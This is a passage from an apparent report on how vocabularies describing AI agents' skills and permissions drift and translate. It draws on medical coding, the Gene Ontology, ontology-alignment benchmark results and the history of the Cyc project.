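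A term's meaning can shift even when the maintainers change nothing, because the things it refers to have changed. In 1990, "mobile phone" meant a device for making calls. It now refers to a pocket computer with a camera.

### Cimino's rules for medical vocabularies

Hospitals keep patient records for decades, so the people who built medical vocabularies ran into these problems early. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) lists twelve requirements, several of which are meant to keep terms from changing meaning.

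One rule is that a concept's meaning must never change once the concept is in the vocabulary. Maintainers may rename it or mark it as out of use. When they add "percutaneous pacemaker", for example, they can rename the old "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker", because that is what it already meant. But they may not rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because some patients who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may have had something else. They also have to keep a concept after doctors stop using it, so that people can still interpret old records.

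Cimino also wants identifiers to have no meaning of their own. If the code 1280 shows that a concept belongs under 1200, maintainers who move the concept must either change its code or leave it with a misleading one. Codes with one digit per level also allow only ten concepts under each parent.

A vocabulary should have no catch-all categories, because their definitions depend on the rest of the vocabulary. When maintainers make changes, they should publish what they changed and why. They can add terms, refine existing ones and make minor name changes, but they should not reuse an old code for a new concept or rename a term in a way that alters its meaning.

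Because catch-all labels are banned, a doctor who finds no exact label has to choose a broader one and perhaps add detail. In Cimino's example, a doctor records a patient's pneumonia in the lower lobe of the left lung as "pneumonia" with the modifier "left lower lobe". If the vocabulary later gains a "left lower lobe pneumonia" label, a search for that label will miss this patient unless the software can work out that the two descriptions are equivalent. Cimino therefore also asks for formal definitions that software can compare, which OASF's skill labels lack.

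### What happened to the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for describing what genes do. It consists of terms, such as "cell cycle", and comes with annotations that link genes to those terms. Researchers who compare sick and healthy people often end up with a list of hundreds of genes that are unusually active or inactive in a disease. To interpret the list, they check whether any term applies to more of these genes than chance would explain. If there are N genes in total, K of them have the term, n are on the list, and k are on the list and have the term, the probability of getting at least k by chance is

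P = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), for i from k up to the smaller of K and n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A small P suggests that the disease involves whatever the term describes. The experiment determines which genes are on the list, but K and k depend on the annotations available at the time. The same experiment can therefore give a different answer a few years later.

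Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, measured how much the results of gene-list analyses change as the Gene Ontology is revised. They reanalysed gene lists from 104 disease analyses, based on more than 23,000 human samples, using yearly versions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015. They tried every pairing of one year's terms with another year's annotations to separate the effects of the two. They compared two sets of results by dividing the number of terms in both by the number in either, so identical results score 1 and results with nothing in common score 0.

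The median score against the 2015 results was 0.27 with recent annotations but the terms and hierarchy of 2004. It was between 0.038 and 0.1 with a recent ontology but annotations from 2004 to 2010. Changes in how people had applied the terms therefore affected the results even more than changes to the terms themselves.

For example, biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to the influenza virus by producing interferon-gamma, a protein that activates other defences. The Gene Ontology had no term for the response to interferon-gamma until March 2008. Up to 2011, curators had linked only 15 genes to the term, two of which were among the 967 on the influenza list. The analysis didn't identify the term until 2012, when the number of linked genes rose to 87. A researcher who analysed the same data in 2010 would have missed a well-known part of the disease.

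A low score can come from new findings as well as from lost ones, so the low scores do not mean that most of the early conclusions were false. For influenza, the 2004 version gave 4 significant terms and the 2015 version gave 112. Even if all 4 had been among the 112, the score would have been only 4/112, or about 0.04. The 2004 results were still not much use, because none of the 4 terms had anything to do with the immune system.

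*A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* reports that Groß and colleagues found such results surprisingly stable in an earlier study. Unlike Tomczak and colleagues, they gave credit when a new analysis produced a different term with a similar meaning. Tomczak and colleagues reply that the earlier study used only two datasets and covered at most four years of change. Both findings are probably right, since small yearly changes can add up to large ones over a decade.

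In a directory of agents, the records correspond to the annotations. When maintainers add a label for a new skill, agents that already have the skill will not appear in searches for it until their developers update the records. In the influenza case, the annotations took four years to catch up with the new term.

### Breaks in death statistics

Governments classify deaths using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which went through ten revisions in the twentieth century, according to *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes*. After a revision, deaths from a particular cause can seem to rise or fall suddenly because officials have started recording some deaths under a different cause.

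Statisticians can measure these jumps by bridge coding, which *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* describes. They code a large set of death certificates twice, under the old rules and the new ones, and calculate a comparability ratio for each cause:

ratio = deaths under the new rules / deaths under the old rules

If coders count 1,000 pneumonia deaths from a set of certificates under the old rules and 800 from the same set under the new ones, the ratio is 0.8. A 20% fall in the published figures that year could then be due entirely to the revision. A ratio from one country probably won't hold in another, because doctors and coders apply the categories differently.

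The jumps were often small. *Cause-specific inequalities in mortality in Scotland* cites European comparisons of the change from the ninth revision to the tenth, which found a visible jump in about 10% of cases. These jumps were small compared with the real changes in Scottish death rates. *Health Convergence Between East and West Germany* reports only a minor effect on a list of 186 causes when Germany adopted the tenth revision in 1998, because the country changed nothing else about its coding system. But the European comparisons covered only broad groups of causes or causes common in old age, so they are weak evidence about narrower categories.

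A change in how coders apply the categories can also cause a break. In 1995, Switzerland changed its official policy for coding causes of death, and *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* estimates correction factors to make the earlier rates comparable with the later ones.

Maintainers of an agent vocabulary could also use bridge coding, by labelling the same few hundred agents under the old and new lists before each release and publishing the differences. This would measure the drift caused by edited definitions and the addition of related terms. Broad labels would probably drift less than narrow ones, but they are also less useful for choosing an agent.

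### How OASF's labels have changed

In April 2025, AGNTCY's skill list for OASF had 44 entries, all related to language. AGNTCY's *Agent Directory Record Example*, which includes a record signed in May 2025, shows a tree of about 90 skills that adds code, mathematics, audio, images and tables. Version 0.8.0 has 136 skills in 15 top-level categories, according to Open Skill Index's *Skills erc-8004*. The new categories include security and agent coordination. AGNTCY's schema server now uses version 1.1.0 by default.

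| Item | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Skill 10306 | "Search" in April 2025 | "information_retrieval_synthesis_search" in 0.7.0 and 1.0.0 |
| Writing code | No label in April 2025 | "text_to_code" in the larger 2025 tree |
| base_skill | Listed in the 2025 tree | Not valid as a skill label from 1.0.0 |
| Number 10702 | The skill "problem solving" in 2025 | The domain "data security" in 1.0.0 |
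| "LLM" | Used throughout the schema | Renamed "Language Model" in 1.0.0 |
| Evaluation module | Removed before 1.0.0 | Restored in 1.0.0 with different requirements |

All 44 of the April skills reappear in the larger tree, and the six skills in the May record have the same names and numbers as before. Cimino would allow the new name for skill 10306. The tree contained two skills called "search" in different branches, and the longer name distinguishes this one, while AGNTCY keeps its number. Skills and domains have separate numbering, so both uses of 10702 are valid, but a program that stores the number without noting which list it belongs to could confuse them.

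The change from "LLM" to "Language Model" is harder to reconcile with Cimino's rules, which require a new concept when a term's meaning widens. AGNTCY's *Releases* explains that the new name is more inclusive of small language models, so the term now covers more than it did. The harm is slight, although a program that used the old term to find large models may now also find small ones.

From version 1.0.0, OASF's validator also rejects base_skill, the generic entry that the other skills build on. This prevents developers from using it as a catch-all, in line with Cimino's advice.

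OASF's skill numbers encode the hierarchy, which goes against Cimino's advice on identifiers. If AGNTCY moved text summarization (10202) out of natural language generation (102), it would have to change the skill's number or keep one that points to the wrong parent. The text labels have the same weakness. Open Skill Index's examples for version 0.8.0 include two paths for summarization, one that includes natural language generation and one that omits it. A program that looks for exact path matches would treat them as different skills.

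Adding new labels has also changed what some old labels convey. In April 2025, the developer of a coding agent might have chosen "problem solving" because there was no label for writing code. Once "text_to_code" existed, a new record with "problem solving" and no coding label probably described some other kind of agent. This would be true even if nobody had edited the definition of "problem solving".

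Some of the April definitions were too vague to give a term a consistent meaning. "Natural Language Understanding" and "Semantic Understanding" had the same definition, "the ability to understand the meaning of a given situation or event". Two developers with identical agents could correctly choose different labels.

### Old copies of the list

People also keep using old versions of a vocabulary after its maintainers have updated it. *GOATOOLS*, a paper presenting a software library for Gene Ontology analysis, cites a finding by Wadi and colleagues that outdated versions had affected thousands of recent studies, leading researchers to markedly underestimate what could be learned from their gene lists.

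Something similar could happen with OASF. Agent0, a software kit for registering agents on a blockchain, contains its own copy of the skills and domains from OASF version 0.8.0. In *feat*, a proposed change to the kit, gilbertsahumada pointed out that other projects could not read this copy and had to keep their own, which risked version mismatches. One project, trust8004, uses local copies to turn its users' wording into OASF labels. A comment in the example code warns that such a copy "may drift from SDK" (the kit).

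Under the proposal, projects could read the kit's copy directly. Their labels would match the kit's, but they would all use version 0.8.0 until the kit's maintainers updated that copy. A routine software update could then give every project a new list of labels, even if its developers had not checked the changes.

### Code generation in 2025 and 2026

The label "code generation" can stay the same while the abilities it covers change greatly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability on mostly software tasks by time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of work for a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set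 of tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

In March 2025, "code generation" suggested an agent that could write a function or fix a small bug. By November 2026, it could also mean an agent with an even chance of completing more than three days' work. A directory that lists both agents gives them the same label.

The label's definition has not changed, since both agents turn instructions into code. But people use labels to make decisions, and those often depend on how much an agent can do. Someone searching for a coding agent can try a few and reject the weak ones. Differences in ability are a bigger problem for a risk review. In the framework of Khoo and colleagues, for example, risk scores for "Code Execution" that were reasonable for the agents of early 2025 may be too low for later ones, even if the label and its list of risks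 are the same.

Adding a dated test result to a label would help it keep its meaning. "Completes half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, as tested in March 2025" remains true of that version of the agent after better ones appear. But the label applies only to the tested version, so it needs replacing whenever the model or its scaffold changes.

### What each remedy can stop

Supporters of fixed vocabularies reply that maintainers already have ways to manage change, and these do work against some kinds of drift:

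| Remedy | Edited definition | Changed neighbours | Changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number in each record | Readers can look up the old definition | Readers can look up the old list | No help |
| Permanent identifiers | Prevent confusion if maintainers also keep the meaning fixed | No help | No help |
| Deprecation | Maintainers retire a label instead of redefining it | No help | Helps only once someone notices the change |
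| Dated test results | Show what the agent did, whatever the label now means | Same benefit | Show the level of ability at the time |

Every OASF record includes the version of the schema it follows, so a reader who finds "problem solving" in a record from April 2025 can check that no coding label existed then. *FunSet* applies the same idea to biology, with a "time machine" that lets researchers rerun an analysis under an earlier version of the Gene Ontology. This works only while the old versions remain available, and AGNTCY has already dropped 0.7.0. The version number also doesn't show which newer labels fit an agent, so someone has to label the agent again to find out.

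OASF's rules on identifiers and deprecation are weaker than Cimino's. AGNTCY requires each skill's number to be unique within its hierarchy, but that rule still allows a new skill to take a retired skill's number. Contributors can flag an outdated field or object in the schema, naming its replacement and the version in which the change took effect, but the instructions include no procedure for skill labels.

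The project saves breaking changes for major releases, but a new skill label can appear in a minor release because it makes no existing record invalid. Readers therefore get little warning when a new label changes what they would infer from the labels beside it. AGNTCY also gives each record an identifier calculated from its contents. This lets anyone confirm that the labels are the ones the developer published, but not that they still have the same meaning.

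For permissions, edited definitions are the greatest danger. Suppose maintainers widen "write files" to include deleting them. If the software applies the new definition to old approvals, every agent that could write files can now delete them, although no administrator agreed to that. The software should interpret each permission under the version in force when someone approved it. A search service has less need for old definitions, because it can convert old labels to the current list and let the requester reject any agent that no longer fits.

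## Whether one vocabulary can be translated into another

Even if the terms in every vocabulary kept their meanings, developers would still describe their agents with different vocabularies. OASF has its skill list, Khoo and colleagues have 13 labels, and AgentBound has 18. *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes another vocabulary, with labels such as "memory.vector" and "orchestration.parallel". Anyone who receives agents described in two of these vocabularies needs mappings, which are statements that a term in one corresponds to a term in the other.

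The closest OASF label to ACPM's "orchestration.parallel" is probably "multi_agent_planning" or "agent_coordination", but the match is uncertain because ACPM's labels name software features, while OASF's name abilities. A platform could run ten agents in parallel even if none of them can plan.

Translating n vocabularies directly into one another takes n(n − 1)/2 sets of mappings, so seven vocabularies need 21. Mapping all seven to a common hub takes only seven sets, but then every translation has two steps, and either can go wrong.

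### Kinds of match

Suppose term a covers the set of things A, and term b covers the set B. The match from a to b can take several forms:

| Match | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A = B | "Delete files" to "remove files" |
| Broader | B contains all of A and more | "Read files" to "file access" |
| Narrower | A contains all of B and more | "File access" to "read files" |
| Overlapping | A and B share some members, but neither contains the other | "Contract work" to "translation" |
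| Related | The subjects are connected, but A and B need not share any members | "Send email" to "manage contacts" |

A term in one vocabulary can also match a combination of terms in the other. "Read files" might correspond exactly to "file access" with the mode set to read-only. Such complex matches would solve many of the problems that inexact matches cause, but software is poor at finding them.

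### How programs find mappings

The simplest programs for matching terms between vocabularies compare names. Others compare structure, assuming that two terms probably correspond if the terms above and below them do. A program can also compare instances, the things people have labelled with each term. If nearly every agent listed under "summarization" in one directory appears under "text condensing" in another, the labels probably mean the same thing. More recent programs use a language model to judge whether two terms match.

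Researchers score these programs against a reference list of correct mappings:

precision = correct mappings found / all mappings proposed

recall = correct mappings found / all mappings in the reference list

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative has compared programs that match terms between vocabularies since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, by Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, covers 20 programs and 12 groups of tasks. One task was to match terms for mouse anatomy with terms for human anatomy. Another used seven vocabularies about organising conferences, which make 21 pairs.

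| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Identical names only | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 |
| Anatomy | Matcha (best F1) | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| Conferences | Identical names only | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Conferences | ALIN (best F1) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Matcha proposed 1,485 anatomy mappings, about 1,412 of them correct. The conference vocabularies were much harder to match, and about a quarter of the matches between identical names were wrong. Agent vocabularies are probably more like the conference ones, because the people writing agent vocabularies have no long-established terminology to draw on.

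People also disagree about some of the conference mappings. The organisers made a second reference list by asking a group of people to vote on each mapping. When they counted only mappings that at least half the group accepted, the recall of one program, Agent-OM, rose from 0.60 to 0.72. So many people would reject some of the mappings it had missed.

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that methods for matching terms have stopped improving. Complex matches remain especially difficult. Only one program entered the test of complex matches between vocabularies about conferences, and none of the complex matches it proposed was correct.

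### Vocabularies that mostly overlap

Most of the initiative's tasks require only exact matches. In 2025 it added a group of tasks that also includes broader, narrower and overlapping ones. Half of its datasets come from industrial standards for classifying products, which are a good comparison for agent vocabularies because different organisations built them to describe much the same things.

| Pair of standards | Exact matches | One term contains the other | Overlaps | Best F1 |
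|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClass and UNSPSC | 329 | 1,884 | 55,573 | 0.2% |
| eClass and GPC | 251 | 1,630 | 11,014 | 0.4% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 255 | 1,627 | 17,738 | 0.6% |
| ETIM and eClass | 2,371 | 1,016 | 291 | 44.1% |

For eClass and UNSPSC, fewer than 1% of the correct mappings are exact. The programs' very low scores partly reflect the huge number of overlaps, which they had little need to detect in earlier years. But giving credit for partly correct answers raised the best average on the industrial datasets only from 9.1% to 12.7%.

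Two standards can correspond closely, as ETIM and eClass do. Maintainers of agent vocabularies could aim for this by agreeing on the boundaries between skills, which would help more than better mapping software.

### Mappings that contradict each other

Mappings that each look reasonable can be contradictory together. Suppose that in one vocabulary, no tool can be both a "read-only tool" and a "writing tool". In a second vocabulary, "file editor" is a kind of "file tool". A program maps "file tool" to "read-only tool", because most file tools only read, and maps "file editor" to "writing tool". Every file editor is then both a read-only tool and a writing tool, which the first vocabulary rules out, so no file editor can exist under the combined vocabularies.

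Such contradictions were common in the 2025 results. ALIN had the best F1 on the conference vocabularies, but 7 of its sets of mappings were contradictory, as were 9 of Matcha's. LogMap, which checks its candidate mappings for contradictions, had no contradictory sets and scored almost as well as ALIN, with an F1 of 0.64. In the anatomy task, only 4 of the 11 programs produced mappings free of contradictions, and all 4 were versions of LogMap.

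Contradictions can reveal a bad mapping, but only a vocabulary with formal rules can produce them. OASF's skill tree has no rule that any two skills exclude each other, so a program could map its labels very badly without causing a contradiction.

### Language models as mappers

Language models help most clearly when they check another program's work. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) describes a method that consults a language model only about the main program's uncertain mappings. The initiative's results include both LogMap and LogMapLLM, a version that uses a language model. Without training examples, LogMapLLM had a higher F1 on all five biomedical tasks, by 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points. On anatomy, LogMapLLM had higher precision than LogMap (0.964 against 0.917) and slightly lower recall, but it took 500 seconds instead of 8.

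*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor) presents a program that relies more heavily on language models. Agent-OM came second on anatomy, with an F1 of 0.92. On the conference vocabularies it scored only 0.61, and its mappings broke more logical consistency rules than any other program's. On one task about tumours it scored 0.21, against 0.78 for LogMapLLM. Current language models may well do better than these 2025 entries.

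A person can also check the mappings, but wrong answers can make the results worse. The organisers simulated a user who answered ALIN's questions about 554 conference mappings. ALIN's F1 was 0.67 without the user. It rose to 0.79 when every answer was correct, but fell to 0.64 when 20% were wrong.

### The official crosswalk between disease codes

US hospitals and insurers had to translate a whole vocabulary in October 2015, when they switched from the ninth to the tenth version of their classification of diseases. They had an official crosswalk between the two, the General Equivalence Mappings. Andrew Boyd and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago had examined how complicated the crosswalk was in 2013.

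*Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* describes the crosswalk between old and new medical codes as a network, with codes as points and mappings as lines between them. In the simplest pattern, one old code matches one new code. In others, an old code splits into several new ones, several old codes merge into one, or a code has no counterpart. The remaining mappings are "convoluted", meaning that they link several codes from each version. For example, old code A might map to new codes X and Y, while Y maps back to old code B. Translating a record forward and then back could therefore change the diagnosis.

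Becker's ASC reports that 36% of codes had convoluted mappings, with the share ranging from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. insideARM reports that the researchers also studied 24,008 visits to 217 emergency departments. Diagnoses with convoluted mappings accounted for 27% of emergency department costs.

Codes that are hard to translate can make up a large share of a vocabulary but a smaller share of its use. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* found that 43% of the codes internists commonly used could cause financial disruption or administrative errors, but that these accounted for 14% of payments. A directory of agents could likewise have many doubtful mappings that seldom affect a search, so its maintainers should check the most heavily used labels first.

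Both studies counted mappings that might cause trouble, not actual mistakes. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) used insurance claims for more than 18 million people to examine what happened after the switch. The prevalence of some diagnostic categories suddenly rose or fell by at least 20%, a break like those that revisions cause in death statistics.

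Even closely related vocabularies lose detail in translation. *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* describes converting 946 German disease codes to the US version of the same classification. The researchers found exact matches for 721 codes, matched another 119 by their first three symbols, and inspected the remaining 106 by hand. They ended up with only 870 different US codes because some German codes mapped to the same broader US code. As a result, the US codes alone aren't enough to recover all the original German codes.

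### Three mappings in a row

Suppose an agent's skill label passes from its developer's vocabulary to a hub, from the hub to a directory, and from the directory to a customer. If each mapping is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. With LogMap's precision on the conference vocabularies, 0.76, it would be only 44%. Real errors are probably not independent. If an ambiguous word such as "search" causes trouble at every step, the errors will fall on the same few labels and more of the others will come through intact.

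Inexact matches can also produce a wrong result even when every mapping is correct. "Read files" has a correct broader match in "file access", which has a correct narrower match in "delete files". A program that follows both mappings will translate "read files" as "delete files". It can safely conclude that the last term includes the first only if every step is an exact or broader match.

The web of data, a collection of datasets that publishers link together in a form software can read, has a similar problem with its "same as" link. The link means that two names refer to one thing, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. Halpin and others described its misuse in 2010. For instance, if a publisher uses it to connect a city with the city's government, software may conclude that the government has two million inhabitants. The error can spread because if A is the same as B and B is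 the same as C, then A is the same as C.

### When "read files" becomes "file access"

AgentBound has separate labels for reading, writing and deleting files. Suppose a company moves its agents to a system with a single permission, "file access", that covers all three. The mapping program finds no exact match for "read files" and chooses the broader label:

approved = {read}

granted = {read, write, delete}

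Every agent that could read files can now also change and delete them. The agents' normal work continues, so nobody has a reason to look for a problem until an agent damages something.

The same mapping would do little harm in a search, because a person who gets an unsuitable agent can try another, but a wrong permission takes effect before anyone can reject it.

A mapping program can avoid this error if its input includes the type of match and whether the policy permits or forbids the labelled action. It should accept only exact or narrower matches for permissions, and only exact or broader matches for prohibitions. If it translated a ban on "write files" into a ban on the narrower "overwrite files", the agent could still create new files.

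Zou and colleagues' rule that authority may only shrink would not catch a bad translation. If the system translates the original limit as "file access" and the agent then requests "file access", the request is within the translated limit even if it exceeds the original one. To catch the error, the program would have to check the mapping, or keep the original permission and compare the agent's actual operations with it.

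### Two proposals for agents

The Internet-Draft *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which agents must check whether they understand each other's terms before starting a task. If they use the same vocabulary in compatible versions, they have a direct match. If they use different vocabularies but have a file of mappings between the two, they have a mapped match. Otherwise, they reject the task or fall back on another method.

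A program can create the mappings by comparing names, structure and behaviour (a capability's expected inputs and outputs, and its past success). Each mapping gets a score from 0 to 1. An agent should reject mappings that score below its own threshold or ask a user to confirm them.

In the draft's example, one agent needs radiology reports summarised and another offers to summarise clinical notes. The mapping file links the two with a confidence of 0.91 but does not record whether the match is exact, broader or merely related. If radiology reports are a kind of clinical note, the second label is broader, and an agent that summarises ordinary notes well may still do badly on radiology. A high score can reflect confidence that two terms are related, even if they do not mean the same thing.

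The draft's goal is "deterministic semantic interoperability", but each agent sets its own threshold, so an agent with a threshold of 0.90 would accept this mapping and one with 0.95 would reject it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that attackers could tamper with mapping files, and recommend checking where mappings come from before using them in critical tasks. That would help against a forged mapping from "read files" to "file access", but not if someone made the same mapping in good faith.

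Payne and colleagues are much stricter about inexact matches. Their framework is for agents choosing a knowledge graph, a database of facts linked by an ontology. It calculates what share of a task's terms the ontology covers:

coverage = task terms with a meaning the ontology fixes / all task terms

A term counts if it belongs to the vocabulary the publisher exposes, or if the ontology's definitions leave it only one possible meaning once the meanings of the exposed terms are known. A single link marking one term as broader or narrower than another is not enough. If an agent knows only that "read files" falls under "file access", then "read files" could mean almost any part of file access. Two links that place each term under the other are enough, because the terms must then cover the same things.

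Payne and colleagues give the example of finding researchers who have never been invited speakers. The task needs six terms, and one database defines only three of them, so its coverage is 0.5. The name "Invited_speaker" appears in the data, but the agent cannot rely on it without a definition. The agent should use a database without further help only if coverage is 1. Otherwise it looks for a mapping service that can supply the missing terms. Payne and colleagues want these services to declare in advance which terms they can map.

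This test would reject "file access" as a translation of "read files", but it would also reject many loose matches that are good enough for search. It also requires formal definitions, which OASF's skill labels lack. Even with full coverage, several databases may not work together, because they may define the same term in conflicting ways. Payne and colleagues leave that problem open and have not yet tested the framework on real knowledge graphs.

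### Mapping by task or by test

Another reply is that people can compare agents by testing them, so nobody needs to translate the labels. A hospital that needs radiology reports summarised can give the same 50 reports to several agents and compare the summaries. It doesn't matter whether the developers wrote "report summary" or "note summarization", and no errors build up along a chain of mappings. The hospital still has to decide what counts as a good summary, but it can do so once, in its own terms.

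The framework of Payne and colleagues is only a partial test of translation, since it checks only the terms that a particular task needs. A database that omits most of medicine can still suit a task about conferences. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour, which is closer to a real test, but they report no trial of it in their draft.

The available evidence for abilities is not encouraging, since testing agents before ranking them helped little, if at all, in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A language model wrote the test prompts, so tests built from a requester's own work might do better. But they would also take more work, because someone has to run every candidate and grade the results. Testing an agent on 50 radiology reports would also provide little information about whether it can summarise a patient's whole medical history.

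Tests are more convincing for permissions. After translating "read files", an administrator can have a test program try to read, write and delete a file. If anything except reading succeeds, the mapping is too broad. The test takes seconds and needs no judgement about quality. But it has to include every operation the new label allows. An administrator who tested only reading and writing would not notice that the label also allows deleting.

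## What the Cyc project showed about hand-built ontologies

Nobody would need mappings if everyone used one vocabulary that covered every subject. The longest attempt to build one began in 1984, when the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form that software can reason with. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) proposed Cyc as a standard ontology for the web and electronic commerce.

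### What Lenat set out to do

The expert systems of the early 1980s applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists, and they made absurd mistakes outside their speciality. Lenat wanted to add what everybody knows, which people seldom write down because it is too obvious. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

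Lenat thought a program could not pick up this knowledge by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to understand either sentence. Lenat concluded that people would have to enter about a million assertions by hand before Cyc could begin to learn from text, which he expected to happen in the mid-1990s.

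Cyc's staff began with encyclopedia articles, but soon decided to encode what a reader must already know to understand them. Their first formal language worked like a form with slots to fill in. It was awkward for statements that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so they moved to a version of predicate logic.

Cyc's staff also looked for ways to write fewer rules and terms. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and a rule for every pair, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", would have meant about a million rules. The staff instead wrote one general rule that two occupations are usually independent unless one is a kind of the other, plus about a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors". They could also build new terms from existing ones, so "LiquidForm(nitrogen)" refers to liquid nitrogen without a separate entry.

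### The forecasts and the outcome

Lenat repeatedly expected Cyc to grow faster than it did:

| Date of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, enough for Cyc to learn more easily by reading | About 1 million hand-written assertions by 1995 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from volunteers online | About 30 million after four decades |

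The last figure comes from Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, a 2025 history that also puts the total cost at $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat's 1995 paper covers only the first 11 years, so it cannot confirm these totals, but it does allow a rough check:

| | Lenat, 1984 to 1995 | Liu, whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | About 1 million | About 30 million |
| Person-years | About 100 | About 2,000 |
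| Assertions per person-year | About 10,000 | About 15,000 |

The two accounts are consistent, and they suggest that entering knowledge became only about 50% more productive, whereas Lenat had expected Cyc to take over much of the work. The comparison is rough because Lenat counted only hand-written assertions, and Liu's total may include others.

The dollar figures are harder to reconcile. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded in the mid-1990s to continue the project, puts spending at $100 million in the first decade and "hundreds of millions" over more than three decades. The second figure is consistent with Liu's total. But $100 million for Lenat's 100 person-years would be $1 million per person-year, ten times the average Liu's figures imply. Some of the money may have paid for things other than building the knowledge base, and Cycorp's figure comes from a page that promotes its products.

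The number of assertions is also a poor measure of success. Lenat called it a "red herring", since the occupation rules show that a thousand assertions can replace a million. Whether Cyc learned to extend its own knowledge matters more. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever reached general intelligence, and says Cycorp's secrecy makes Cyc's abilities harder to judge.

Other researchers also used statistics to solve some of Lenat's problems, although Lenat had written that statistics could not resolve sentences like the one about the demonstrators. Researchers later made such sentences into a test, the Winograd schema challenge. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report that programs now do well on it without the explicit common sense it was meant to test.

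### Why Cyc split into microtheories

At first, Cyc's staff tried to word each assertion so that it would be true everywhere, and put them all in one large pool. This failed because much of common sense is true only under certain conditions. For example, the assertion that you can usually see people's noses conflicts with the assertion that you cannot see anything in total darkness when both are in the same pool.

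The staff stopped keeping assertions in a single pool and put each one into one or more contexts, which they called microtheories. A microtheory must be internally consistent but may conflict with others. One describes everyday situations in which people are sighted and there is enough light, and another describes total darkness. Others cover weddings, camping trips, or stories in which vampires exist. Lenat's team also used microtheories to avoid settling some old philosophical questions. For example, they wrote several models of time and kept each in its own context instead of looking for the one correct theory.

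Cyc can still move knowledge between contexts if it also carries over any assumptions that the new context does not share. Let A(c) be the assumptions of context c. If the assertion p is true in c₁, then c₂ can import it as

(A(c₁) \ A(c₂)) → p

The part in brackets is the set of assumptions that c₁ makes and c₂ does not. For the noses, the calculation goes like this:

1. The everyday context assumes sighted people and enough light.
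2. The darkness context assumes sighted people and no light.
3. The assumption they don't share is enough light.
4. The imported assertion becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses".

This is true even in the dark, where it simply never applies, so the contradiction disappears.

A drawback of microtheories is that somebody has to decide which one each assertion belongs in. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one.

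Cyc's staff also gave up on numerical confidence scores. They had originally given each assertion a score, such as 0.99982 for one that was almost always true. Nobody knew the real probabilities, and with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, tiny differences could decide which rule overrode another. The staff switched to treating most assertions as true by default and stating explicitly when one was less likely than another. The scores that Zhang and colleagues propose for mappings between agent vocabularies could cause the same problem if many organisations assign them without a shared method.

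### How much other teams could reuse

In the late 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA tested whether existing ontologies could speed up the building of new ones. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme gave teams general terms and asked them to build systems that could answer an analyst's questions about an international crisis. Experts graded the answers to questions such as what risks Iran could expect if it sponsored a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia.

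Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied the first year and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. Two later accounts cover the work of one group, at the research institute SRI, over both years: Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, and Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000), in *Using Prior Knowledge*. The group started from an "upper ontology" of about 3,000 very general terms, most or all of them from Cyc. Reusing it took five steps:

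| Step | What the group did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Converted the ontology into a format its software could read | Cyc's "genls" became "subclass-of" |
| Comprehension | Browsed the hierarchy and documentation to learn what the terms meant | Finding the right place for a new concept |
| Slicing | Selected the part the project needed | The final slice had 2,544 of about 16,400 statements |
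| Reformulation | Changed the form of some knowledge to suit its reasoning program | "Mother" became a function, which guarantees that everyone has exactly one |
| Merging | Combined its work with that of other groups | Choosing one way to record that someone supports an attack |

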